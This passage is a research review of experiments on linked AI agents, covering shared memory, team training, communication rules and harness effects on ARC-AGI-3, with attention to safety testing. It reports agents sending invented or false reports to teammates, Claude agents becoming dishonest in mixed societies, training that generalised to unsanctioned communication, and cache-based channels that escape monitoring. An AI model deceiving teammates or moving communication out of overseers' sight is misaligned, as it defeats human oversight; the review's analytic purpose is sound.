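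The formula assumes that agents fail independently and that a breakthrough is easy to copy. If both hold, a tester could predict the jump from how often single agents pass each level. With only the count of finished games, 0 out of 64, the tester would have no basis for a prediction.

The LP85 result also holds after adjusting for token use. Teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, so a team of five should be compared with roughly ten separate agents. Zero successes in 64 single-agent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, and at that rate ten agents would solve the game 37% of the time. The team solved it in 13 of 20 attempts (65%). This is good evidence of a superadditive gain, and on this one game the gain was large enough to count as a capability jump.

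The average over all the games is less reliable. Park and colleagues calculate that matching a team of five would take 33 separate agents. But teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, and most of their lead came from two of those, LP85 and FT09. On each of the other two, the published rates imply that single agents succeeded once in 64 attempts. Those two successes account for about half of the 33 agents' score, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate of 33 substantially.

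Sharing did not always help. Separate agents did better when each was limited to fewer than about 400,000 output tokens, because the benefits of sharing did not yet make up for the overhead of reading and writing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the newer version of the command-line benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues suggest this is because the feedback on those tasks doesn't reliably show which of two partial solutions is better. In a game, by contrast, clearing a level proves that an idea works. The lack of reliable feedback may also explain why debating teams gain so little, since debaters usually can't check one another's answers.

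Using a better model helped far more than connecting copies of a weaker one. Five connected copies of Sonnet 4.6 solved 8% of the games. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet partly because newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, already solve these games easily.

### Passing experience from one generation to the next

Agents can also pool what they have learned about how to work and use it on later tasks. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let coding agents rewrite their own harness, including their tools and working methods, while the model's weights stayed fixed. In each round, the system chose two agents that scored well and solved different tasks from the rest. It gave each agent the records of both, including past changes, an attempt at a failed task and the logs of that attempt. Each agent then wrote an improved version of itself.

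In the control, each agent saw only its own records. Both methods produced 60 agents for the main benchmark and used the same sequence of models, and each method cost about $13,000. With pooled records, the best agent solved 71.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for the control. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

The history of individual tools makes the explanation convincing. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools or features that drove the improvement. The best agent in the pooled run had eight of them, and the best in the control run had five. Agents in the control run had also invented the other four, but in branches that never passed them on to its best agent.

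The size of the gap is less certain. The two agents seem to have taken tests of different lengths, because a score of 56.7% is possible on 60 tasks (34 solved) but not on the benchmark's full 500, while 71.0% is possible on 500 tasks (355 solved) but not on 60. The 14-point gap is only about two standard errors, and an early lucky discovery in one run could account for part of it.

Kim and colleagues found that teams did slightly worse than single agents on SWE-bench Verified. This is compatible with Weng and colleagues' result, because their agents pooled their experience beforehand and then worked on each task alone, so they didn't have to coordinate during the test.

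The pooled run improved over several rounds, but a developer who installed its final harness would get the accumulated gain at once, because the harness also raised the scores of other GPT and Claude models. In a separate test, Weng and colleagues put bugs into an agent's harness. An agent that could see records from a related agent without the bugs repaired itself in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for an agent working alone.

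*CORAL* (2026) measured how often agents used each other's work. Four agents tried to speed up a program, and in 36% of 596 attempts an agent started from another agent's version. These attempts produced an improvement 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and accounted for 66% of new records. Borrowing may not have caused the success, because agents chose when to borrow and may have done so when another version looked especially promising. On a packing problem, agents copied code less often, in 12% of attempts, but they referred to notes left by other agents in 87% of rounds.

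### Societies that build things

In a shared world, what agents build can serve as the memory. SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler released in August 2026, places hundreds of identical agents in a simulated landscape where they gather materials, build devices and write programs to control them. The simulator then removes the agents and exposes the devices to disturbances the agents had not seen. The best of many isolated searches serves as a strong control.

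Connected societies built a wider and more resilient range of technology than isolated agents did, according to the summary in Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026). But isolated search remained competitive at producing the single best device. Downes's commentary, also titled *SwarmWorld* (2026), quotes the study's conclusion that the experiments support "a bounded form of swarm advantage".

That pattern makes sense because a record needs only one success, and many separate searches already provide many chances to succeed. To maintain a working body of technology, agents must repair old devices and build new ones that fit them, so it helps if they can see what already exists. Most reuse in SwarmWorld began when an agent observed a device, not when another agent described it. Agents also took up different roles, such as exploring, building and maintenance, without being told to.

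In Park and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, teams of agents beat separate agents at finding a single best object in both the packing and digit-recognition tasks. These agents received a score for each attempt and could start directly from the leading solution. SwarmWorld's decisive test came after its agents had gone, which may be why its societies were less able to converge on a single best object.

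Sharing a world doesn't guarantee progress, however. For *Agents in Games* (2026), Y Combinator and the company Olam Labs put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents into Minecraft for three hours and told them to "Build a thriving civilization." The agents had a member directory, private messages and shared files. They cut down almost every tree near the starting point within 90 seconds. After nightfall, monsters killed agents 22 times.

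An agent that died came back to life immediately, losing only the equipment it was carrying. The agents nevertheless became steadily more cautious. Ada, the first name in the directory, had become their leader, and after the third night she wrote a plan telling the others to stop distant scouting and wait in lit shelters. Ines kept a ledger of food and approved requests for single fish. The group introduced permits and appointed operators for particular jobs. According to 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report, four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who would spread fertiliser on one wheat field.

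The agents sent about 5,900 messages, or one per agent every 90 seconds. The experiment had no control group, so it is unclear whether the effort of coordinating caused the failure. Fifty agents without messages or shared files might have starved sooner.

Another Minecraft team did much better. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four agents with a chat channel, shared memory and no preassigned roles defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours. This team was smaller, ran on a different model, had nine times as long and pursued a goal with a clear finish. Any of these could explain the better result. This experiment had no single-agent control either. The two runs show that connected agents can sustain a plan for more than a day, but can also persuade each other to do very little.

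### A threshold for agreement

One experiment on large groups did find a mathematical threshold. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested how many agents could agree on an arbitrary choice. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The instructions didn't ask for agreement.

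If $N_+$ agents favour the first option and $N_-$ the second, the average opinion is $m=(N_+-N_-)/N$. It is 1 or −1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the group splits evenly. For nearly every model, the probability that an agent picked the first option followed the same curve:

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right].$$

De Marzo and colleagues use $\beta$, which they call the majority force, to measure how strongly agents follow the majority. When $\beta$ is zero, agents choose at random.

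Suppose 50 agents split 30 to 20, so that $m$ is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each agent picks the majority option 55% of the time, which on average moves the split towards 27.5 to 22.5, so the majority shrinks. If $\beta$ is 3, each agent picks it 77% of the time, and the majority grows. The dividing line is $\beta=1$. Physicists use the same equation to model a magnet, in which atoms line up with their neighbours once the material is cold enough.

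Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force. At $\beta=2$, an agent that sees everyone else agree still chooses the other option 1.8% of the time. A group of ten will often be unanimous anyway, but a group of 1,000 will have about 20 dissenters at any moment. The expected number of dissenters falls below one only when $\beta$ exceeds roughly $\tfrac12\ln N$, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

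For most models, $\beta$ also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a critical group size above which unanimity would take impractically long. That size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\beta$ was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. The figures for the largest groups are rough, since De Marzo and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents only once.

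*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalysed the result and traced the limit to perception. Agents recognised a 75–25 majority perfectly at every group size, but got worse at detecting a slight one as groups grew. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference between models or list lengths when they asked the models simply to count. The difficulty therefore seems to arise only when an agent has to act on what it sees.

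This threshold is one of consensus rather than capability, since the task had no right answer and a unanimous group of 1,000 could do nothing that one agent couldn't. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The critical size tended to rise with a model's score on a general knowledge test, so switching to a higher-scoring model could make a large group start to agree quite suddenly. De Marzo also warned that well-behaved agents could settle on harmful behaviour simply by conforming.

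### False entries, lost variety and the spread of errors

An entry in a shared store can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' example run, the other two agents had separate sequence problems, and both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". The second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. When the first agent looked up its own result and found 77, it recalculated and submitted 52. Rechecking took one step, but an agent that finds a plausible result from ten hours of someone else's work has much less reason to repeat the work.

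In Minecraft, the food ledger listed each agent's health and hunger. These change by the minute, so Ines had to label the figures as reported values, "not live". ShareMem and Mem0 both allow edits to old entries, which helps with slow changes but can't keep up with values that change this quickly.

Pooling also makes agents more likely to share the same error, because a false entry that would have misled one agent with private notes can mislead them all. If eleven agents all rely on one stored answer that has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right only 60% of the time, compared with 75% for eleven independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. Their unanimity also makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

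The same process can narrow a search. If every agent reads the current best solution, they may all work on small variations of it, as the fully connected students did in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. Park and colleagues designed their rules to prevent this. Each agent had to claim a different approach at the start, could switch only when another approach had clearly better results, and had to keep at least one difference of its own after switching. Their gains therefore came from a shared store with rules that protect variety, and a store without such rules might do worse. In *CORAL*, agents borrowed freely, yet more than half of each agent's strategies remained unique to it.

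Both facts and behaviour can spread among agents in a shared world. Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve* reports that researchers at the company Emergence AI ran long simulations of agent societies and saw both friendly acts and crimes set off similar acts by other agents. Claude agents stayed honest in a world of their own but not in one they shared with other models. A wave of similar acts doesn't prove imitation, because agents in the same world also face the same shortages and temptations. But the difference in Claude's behaviour suggests that testing a model only among its own copies can miss how it behaves among other models.

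Developers have begun to add checks. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) notes that teams without central verification can spread errors, and its own design has separate agents review each change before it enters the shared code. The agents must also ignore any instructions they find in retrieved text. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes other proposals, which record the source of each entry and screen entries when an agent writes them and again when another agent reads them. Such checks work best on entries that a program can test, such as code, and most of them would miss a mistaken summary of a long document.

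## Experiments on how agents communicate, and on training them to do it

When each agent holds only part of the information, untrained agents usually fail to pool it, even if they can message each other freely. Better rules for the conversation, or training as a team, can raise their success rate from a few percent to 80% or more without changing the link between them. The gains are much smaller compared with a strong single agent that can reach all the information itself.

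### Agents that don't pool what they know

Psychologists have used a test called the hidden profile since 1985. Every member of a group gets the same shared facts, which favour a wrong answer, plus some private facts. The right answer becomes clear only when the members combine their private facts, and nobody tells them that the others know different things. Human groups do badly on this test. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that groups discuss facts everyone knows far more than facts only one member knows.

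In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave 65 such tasks to teams built from 15 models. In one task, four agents choose between three destinations. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two know facts that count against the tunnel to East Town. North Hill is the right choice, but it looks like the worst one until the agents share their private facts.

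After discussion, the teams were right 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best team, built from Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in teams, so a tester could not have ranked the teams by testing each member alone.

People did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on the three tasks that both tried. Discussion raised the human groups' score from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts from the start.

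The agents mostly failed at telling each other things, and were good at combining facts once they had them. Li, Naito and Shirado showed this by changing the rules of the conversation on 18 of the tasks:

| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of structured exchange, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
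| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, each agent gives one or two facts that bear on the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. This change takes very little effort and raised scores by 55 to 76 points over free discussion. The true gain is probably smaller, because free discussion did unusually badly on these 18 tasks. Over the whole benchmark, free discussion scored 55% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 34% with GPT-4.1.

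Simply telling agents to share information works less well. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised their score on three tasks from about 20% to 47%. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either, and larger teams did worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in teams of three but by less than one point in teams of seven, though the teams of seven were tested on only five tasks.

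A fix that helps one model can make another perform worse. Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

In the arithmetic test by Abrahamsson and colleagues, by contrast, paired agents pooled their results in 49 of 50 runs. This may be because each agent could see that it lacked a number, whereas an agent in a hidden profile has no sign that anything is missing. Li, Naito and Shirado also tested older models, from 2025 or earlier, while Abrahamsson and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra. A newer model might do better on hidden profiles too.

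### Looking for contradictions

Agents that begin with the same information can still help each other if they make different mistakes. *ExComm* (2026), from researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, describes a method that needs no training and lets agents do this while they are still exploring a problem.

Four agents work separately on the same problem, and each keeps a plan and a list of the facts it has established. After every step, a separate checker compares the lists. If one agent has written that a company was founded in 1987 and another has 1978, the checker looks up the date and sends the result only to those two agents. They add the correction to their lists but don't delete the old entry, because the checker might be wrong. A second program compares the plans and redirects an agent whose plan is too similar to another's.

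With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this raised the average score on two mathematics contests and a set of research tasks from 39.8% for four independent agents to 46.2%. With a small Qwen3.5 model, the average rose from 56.7% to 62.3%. The checker uses extra computation, but the researchers still found that *ExComm* had the best trade-off between performance and cost of the methods they tried.

The method works because most mistakes showed up as disagreements between agents. When one agent had a fact wrong, another held a contradictory belief in 67% to 72% of cases and the same wrong belief in only 6% to 14%. Ferreira found that copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, but copies that use tools over many steps run different searches and programs, so they may go wrong at different points. Communication could therefore help more on long tasks than on the short questions used in most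 debate experiments.

A gain of six points is no capability jump, however. The checker also can't see a mistake that all four agents share.

### Rewarding the team

A developer can train agents to communicate instead of writing better rules. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train teams of four agents, all copies of one small Qwen3 model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely.

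In the first task, each of four agents received a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in the right order, so the agents had to share what they knew. They had no leader, roles or turns. Each could message one teammate or all of them, and could choose when to read the messages it received.

Every agent in a team received the same reward. If $S$ is 1 when the team succeeds and 0 when it fails, and $u$ is the share of its token allowance that the team used, the reward is

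$$R=S\,(1-0.25\,u).$$

A team that succeeds with half its tokens gets 0.875. One that succeeds with all of them gets 0.75, and one that fails gets nothing. Eight teams attempted each problem, and the training signal for team $g$ was its distance from their average reward, in standard deviations:

$$A_g=\frac{R_g-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

If two teams succeed with a reward of 0.9 each and six fail, the successful teams get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Each team's signal applies to everything its members wrote. An agent on a successful team that sent its number early is therefore more likely to do so again, even if a teammate gave the final answer.

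Before training, teams solved 1.6% of the held-out problems, although the instructions explained the task and showed an example message. After 200 rounds of training, they solved 93.2%. At first, teams failed mostly because an agent never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, each agent sent one message to all the others. Most of the remaining failures were copying errors by agents that had received every number.

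The shared reward was essential. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own correct answer, success reached just 12.5%. Under that rule, an agent gains nothing by sending its number, and the agents increasingly waited for others to send theirs first. Late in this training, silent agents were right more often than agents that sent messages (5.6% versus 1.8%), but teams with a silent member succeeded less often. Training the model to imitate successful teams produced a success rate of 34.9%.

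The rise from 2% to 93% with a fixed link is as large as any in these experiments. It shows that a team that appears unable to use a link may only need practice. It doesn't show that teams can outdo single agents, because one agent that has all four numbers can easily sort them. Jha and colleagues trained only once under each condition, so further runs might change some of their findings.

The skill partly carried over to larger teams. The model trained in teams of four solved about 55% of problems with eight agents, while the versions trained by imitation or individual reward solved almost none. But it struggled with sixteen agents, because each agent then needs 15 numbers from the others and can fail by missing or miscopying any of them.

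### When linking makes agents worse

The second task allows a fairer comparison, because one agent could solve it alone. Agents searched a maze of 391 rooms for an exit at one of 27 dead ends. Each agent moved through its own copy of the same maze, and the team succeeded when any member found the exit. Jha and colleagues compared four linked agents with four separate ones. Both groups had the same number of training attempts and the same token allowance per agent.

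Some of the models first learned from scripted examples of good searches. For the linked agents, these examples included messages between agents, such as an explorer reporting which branch it was about to take.

| Stage of training | Four linked agents | Best of four separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 13.5% | 15.1% |
| Scripted examples only | 84.9% | 81.8% |
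| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 80.2% |

The untrained agents did worse when linked, so a test on them alone would have suggested that the link was harmful. Agents without the scripted examples often sent invented messages early in training, including claims to have found the exit. After both kinds of training, the link improved results by 9.4 points.

Trained agents used their messages to divide up the maze. All agents saw the doors of a room in the same order, so agents that could not communicate tended to crowd into the first branch and often missed exits behind the third door. Agents that could communicate claimed different branches and succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was.

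The advantage over separate agents is modest and fairly uncertain. With four agents, it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six, it is 7.3 points and remains significant. With eight or more, it disappears because that many separate agents nearly always find the exit.

The result for a single agent is more worrying for safety testing. One copy of the team-trained model, working alone, did 8.3 points worse than one copy of the model trained alone. A tester who followed the usual practice of testing one instance would have rated the team-trained model as weaker, although four linked copies of it were stronger.

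Training did not make the agents careful with each other's reports. Some agents reported that a branch was empty after seeing half of it or less, and 13% of those branches contained the exit. When an agent read a false report about the branch containing the exit, its team succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

Both tasks are artificial, and the models have fewer than two billion parameters. Jha and colleagues also discuss Avalon-M1, which has 120 billion. Its developers likewise trained it with a collective reward, but gave it a fixed structure in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. A single agent allowed to reason for longer, using the same total number of tokens as the team, recovered about three fifths of the team's gain. The developers did not train a single agent on the same tasks, and doing so might have closed more of the gap.

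### Kimi's agent swarm

The best-documented commercial example is from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that learned to direct copies of itself. One instance, the orchestrator, decides whether to split a task, writes instructions for subagents and combines their results. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents' weights fixed. When a team of agents fails, it is hard to tell which agent caused the failure, but with fixed subagents, the training signal applies only to the orchestrator's decisions.

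The reward had three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that subagents actually finish. The last part measures success at the task. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the weights on the first two parts, to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for success at the task.

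Moonshot also limited the length of the slowest chain of work instead of the total work. Suppose an orchestrator takes one step to launch ten subagents, nine of which take 20 steps and one of which takes 30. Moonshot counts this as 31 "critical steps", although the team has taken 211 steps in total. The rule makes sense for a company whose customers are waiting for an answer, but it allows a team many more total steps than a single agent under the same limit.

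| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own tests of large parallel jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

A single agent can achieve most of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its accumulated history whenever its context filled up, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm's main advantage here seems to be that its subagents have fresh contexts. In the other two rows, the single agent could not discard its history, so those gains might also shrink if it could.

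The swarm's speed is more impressive. On WideSearch it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the advantage grew with the score required. Speed can matter as much as accuracy when time is short, such as when defending a network during an attack.

These scores compare a trained swarm with a single agent, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from having subagents. This kind of training has become a normal part of a commercial product. According to Kimi's launch post, K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* offers the feature with the newer K3 model.

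### Sending internal states instead of text

All these agents communicate in text, which is a narrow channel. A model chooses each token from perhaps 150,000 possibilities, so a token carries at most about 17 bits of information. To choose it, the model computes thousands of numbers that represent what it has read so far, and most of the information in them never reaches the other agent.

Agents could share those numbers directly. A running model already stores many of them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again for each new token. If a second instance can read the cache, the first doesn't need to write a summary and the second doesn't need to process one, which should save time and preserve detail.

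Copies of one model can exchange internal activations without training, because the activations mean the same thing in each copy. Jha and colleagues mention earlier systems in which parallel instances read each other's unfinished output through a shared cache. Models with different weights need a trained translator between them, like the connecting layers in CALM.

A shared cache should help most with the failure that Li, Naito and Shirado found, because agents that can read everything a teammate has read don't depend on it to mention each fact. But each agent then has to deal with the whole team's history, so the team loses the benefit of separate contexts, which seems to explain much of Kimi's gain. The system also becomes harder to monitor, since people can read a log of messages but not a cache.

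Faster and richer channels between agents don't always improve results. The Bicameral Model links two copies of a model through such a channel, but the pair did worse than a single copy on ordinary word problems.

### Links that start to work later

If agents must learn to use a connection, a capability jump may come long after someone connects them. A company might connect its agents in January, find no benefit in tests, and leave the connection in place. In June it might install a new version of the model, which the developer has trained in teams of agents. Every connected system that runs on the new version could then become more capable at once, without any new connections.

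The developer sees gradual improvement. Success on the sorting task built up over 200 rounds of training, and Moonshot's training curve rose smoothly. Customers see only the released versions, so they may get months of improvement in one step.

Larger teams would see a steeper rise, for the same reason as in the 50-step task. Suppose an agent needs one fact from each teammate, and each fact arrives and gets recorded correctly with probability $q$. The agent has everything with probability $q^{N-1}$ in a team of $N$:

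| Reliability per fact | Team of four | Team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 73% | 48% |
| 98% | 94% | 87% |

A tester who measured only finished tasks in teams of eight would see almost no change at first. Measuring $q$ would give earlier warning, though only for tasks where the tester knows which facts the agents need. The tester would also need to measure $q$ again in larger teams, because it can fall as the number of messages grows.

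A capability jump could happen without new weights. The structured exchange in the hidden-profile experiments changed only the rules of discussion, and anyone who runs a team could adopt such rules in an afternoon. Training is harder to guard against because it can affect teams that its developer never considered. The sorting agents used their skill in teams twice as large as those they had trained in, and OpenAI believes that its team training generalised to communication that nobody had sanctioned.

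Some of this change has probably happened already. Further training can add little to simple exchanges like those between the GPT-6 Astra agents. There is still room for improvement in harder cases, where agents must work out what their teammates might know or whether to believe them.

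## Experiments on adding and linking tools

Tools and memory can greatly improve a model's performance without any change to the model itself. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% in a minimal harness and about 99% in one that let it write and run code. The low score was no guide to the high one. A tool often produces such a gain by supplying one thing that the model was missing.

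### One missing step

Suppose a task has six steps. A model gets each of the first five right 95% of the time but can't do the sixth, which requires yesterday's exchange rate, because its training ended a year ago. It therefore never completes the task. With a search tool that finds the rate 95% of the time, it succeeds in $0.95^6$, or 74%, of attempts, although it is no better at the other five steps.

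Search supplies facts that were not in the training data. A program can do long, exact calculations that a model tends to get wrong, and stored notes bring back information that has dropped out of the context. None of these helps much if the agent is weak at other parts of the task. If a task had five steps that each had a 50% chance of success, followed by one that required search, adding a search tool would raise the success rate only from zero to about 3%.

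If a task has two missing steps that each need a different tool, a tester who tried the tools one at a time would conclude that both were useless. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of tools grows, since 30 tools form 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

### A log and a program to search it

ARC-AGI-3 offers a real example with two ordinary tools: a complete record of past moves and the ability to run code. Each board is a 64-by-64 grid, which takes about 4,100 tokens as text, so the full history after 500 moves is about 2 million tokens. An agent with a 250,000-token context can hold only about 60 boards.

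An agent with both the full log and the ability to run code can run a program over all 500 boards and get back a single line, such as the number of the move that changed the score. If it has the log but can't run a search on it, it can read only a small part at a time. Running code without the log lets it search only what it happened to save.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a simulator of the rules it had inferred. The agent replayed its recorded moves through the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and used the comparison to revise one of the rules.

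The team measured the log's value by adding it to standard coding agents that could already run code and save their own notes. The log raised the average score across three models by 18 points, with the same limit of 500 moves per game. With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4%, so without it both must have scored between about 20% and 27%. The log also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game that ends when the character dies. Agents played the same dungeon up to five times and kept the log between attempts. This raised their best scores to as much as 2.2 times those of agents without the log.

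In practice, this pair of tools did not produce a sudden jump in scores. Agents without the log got some of its benefit from their own notes, and scores rose steadily as Fox and colleagues gave agents more powerful ways to search the log.

A single agent with a good log also did about as well as a team. In the Arcgentica harness, a coordinator directs four specialised subagents that share a database of findings. Arcgentica scored 39.0% with Opus 4.6, slightly below the single agent's 42.4%. Only one Arcgentica run per game is public, so the difference may be noise.

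Agents can also make their own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes what a newer model did with the same log and a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against the actual game. A tester who lists an agent's tools before a test will miss any that the agent builds during the task.

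### What separated 70.3% from 100%

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two setups differed mainly in what information the model could retain from one move to the next.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explained the two setups when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September. In the standard setup, the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its private reasoning, the text it generates before choosing a move. When the conversation grows too long, the software condenses it (compaction).

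OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard setup had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, or about 43 boards, the setup also dropped the oldest messages.

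ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These results strongly suggest that memory explains most of the gap. Extra reasoning made almost no difference in the adapted setup but mostly helped in the standard one, presumably because the model had to rebuild its understanding of the game at each move there. Extra computation can't explain the gap, because the adapted runs cost between $17,000 and $23,000 each, while the standard runs cost between $26,000 and $50,000.

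It is less clear whether the retained reasoning or the compaction mattered more, because the adapted setup changed both. The model scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, the model had little reasoning to retain, and most of the 61-point gap must come from how the software handled the rest of the history.

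The scoring also magnifies differences between setups. For each level, the benchmark divides a human player's number of moves by the agent's and squares the result. An agent that finished every level but used 19% more moves than the human would score

$$\left(\frac{1}{1.19}\right)^2\approx 71\%.$$

GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% therefore doesn't mean that it failed three games in ten. Some of the gap to 100% may reflect slower play.

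Models from other companies show similar gaps. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% in an adapted one, according to Faisal. The choice of setup can also change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup, scoring about 80%, but trails it in ARC Prize's *Results* table, with 97.7% to GPT-6.2's 100%.

That table can mislead because it compares scores from different setups. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July with the standard setup, and GPT-6 scored almost 100% in September with the adapted one. With the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%. The new model therefore accounts for about 55 points of the apparent 92-point jump, and the change of setup for the other 37.

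According to The Decoder, when OpenAI first published its higher scores, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. This is a good reason to use the standard setup for ranking models. But OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so the standard score underestimated what customers could do with the model. Those customers gained no new capability when ARC Prize introduced the adapted setup.

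### Memory first, then code

For GPT-5.6 Sol, memory alone was not enough. Its scores on the public games come from different teams, so they are not a controlled series, but the differences are very large:

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema, a harness for building and testing simulators | 95.4% |
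| Coding agent that must check its simulator against past moves | about 99% |

The Schema figure is somewhat inflated because, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the games that scored below 80, reran them at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

The last row comes from Rodionov (2026), *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification…*. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so it may have seen them in training. But familiarity alone can't explain the high scores, because the model scored only 13.3% on the same games in the standard setup.

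Rodionov's main experiment tested how much guidance a coding agent needs once it has files and code. All four versions of the agent could write and run programs. The first only had to describe the game's rules in words. The second also had to maintain a working simulator. The third received regular instructions to simplify its simulator, and the fourth also got software for checking the simulator against every recorded move. Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

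The version with the checking software performed best in all four conditions, sometimes narrowly, but used substantially more resources. Switching to the better model or raising the reasoning effort often made more difference than changing the version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the version that only had to describe the rules completed every level, using 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. Ordinary coding tools were enough at that setting, and the special instructions mainly let the model succeed at lower effort.

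By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on this benchmark with improved memory alone, so even the coding tools were no longer needed. It was tested on a private set of games meant to be harder. With the tools, an older model had performed roughly as well as the next model did without them.

### When more software makes an agent worse

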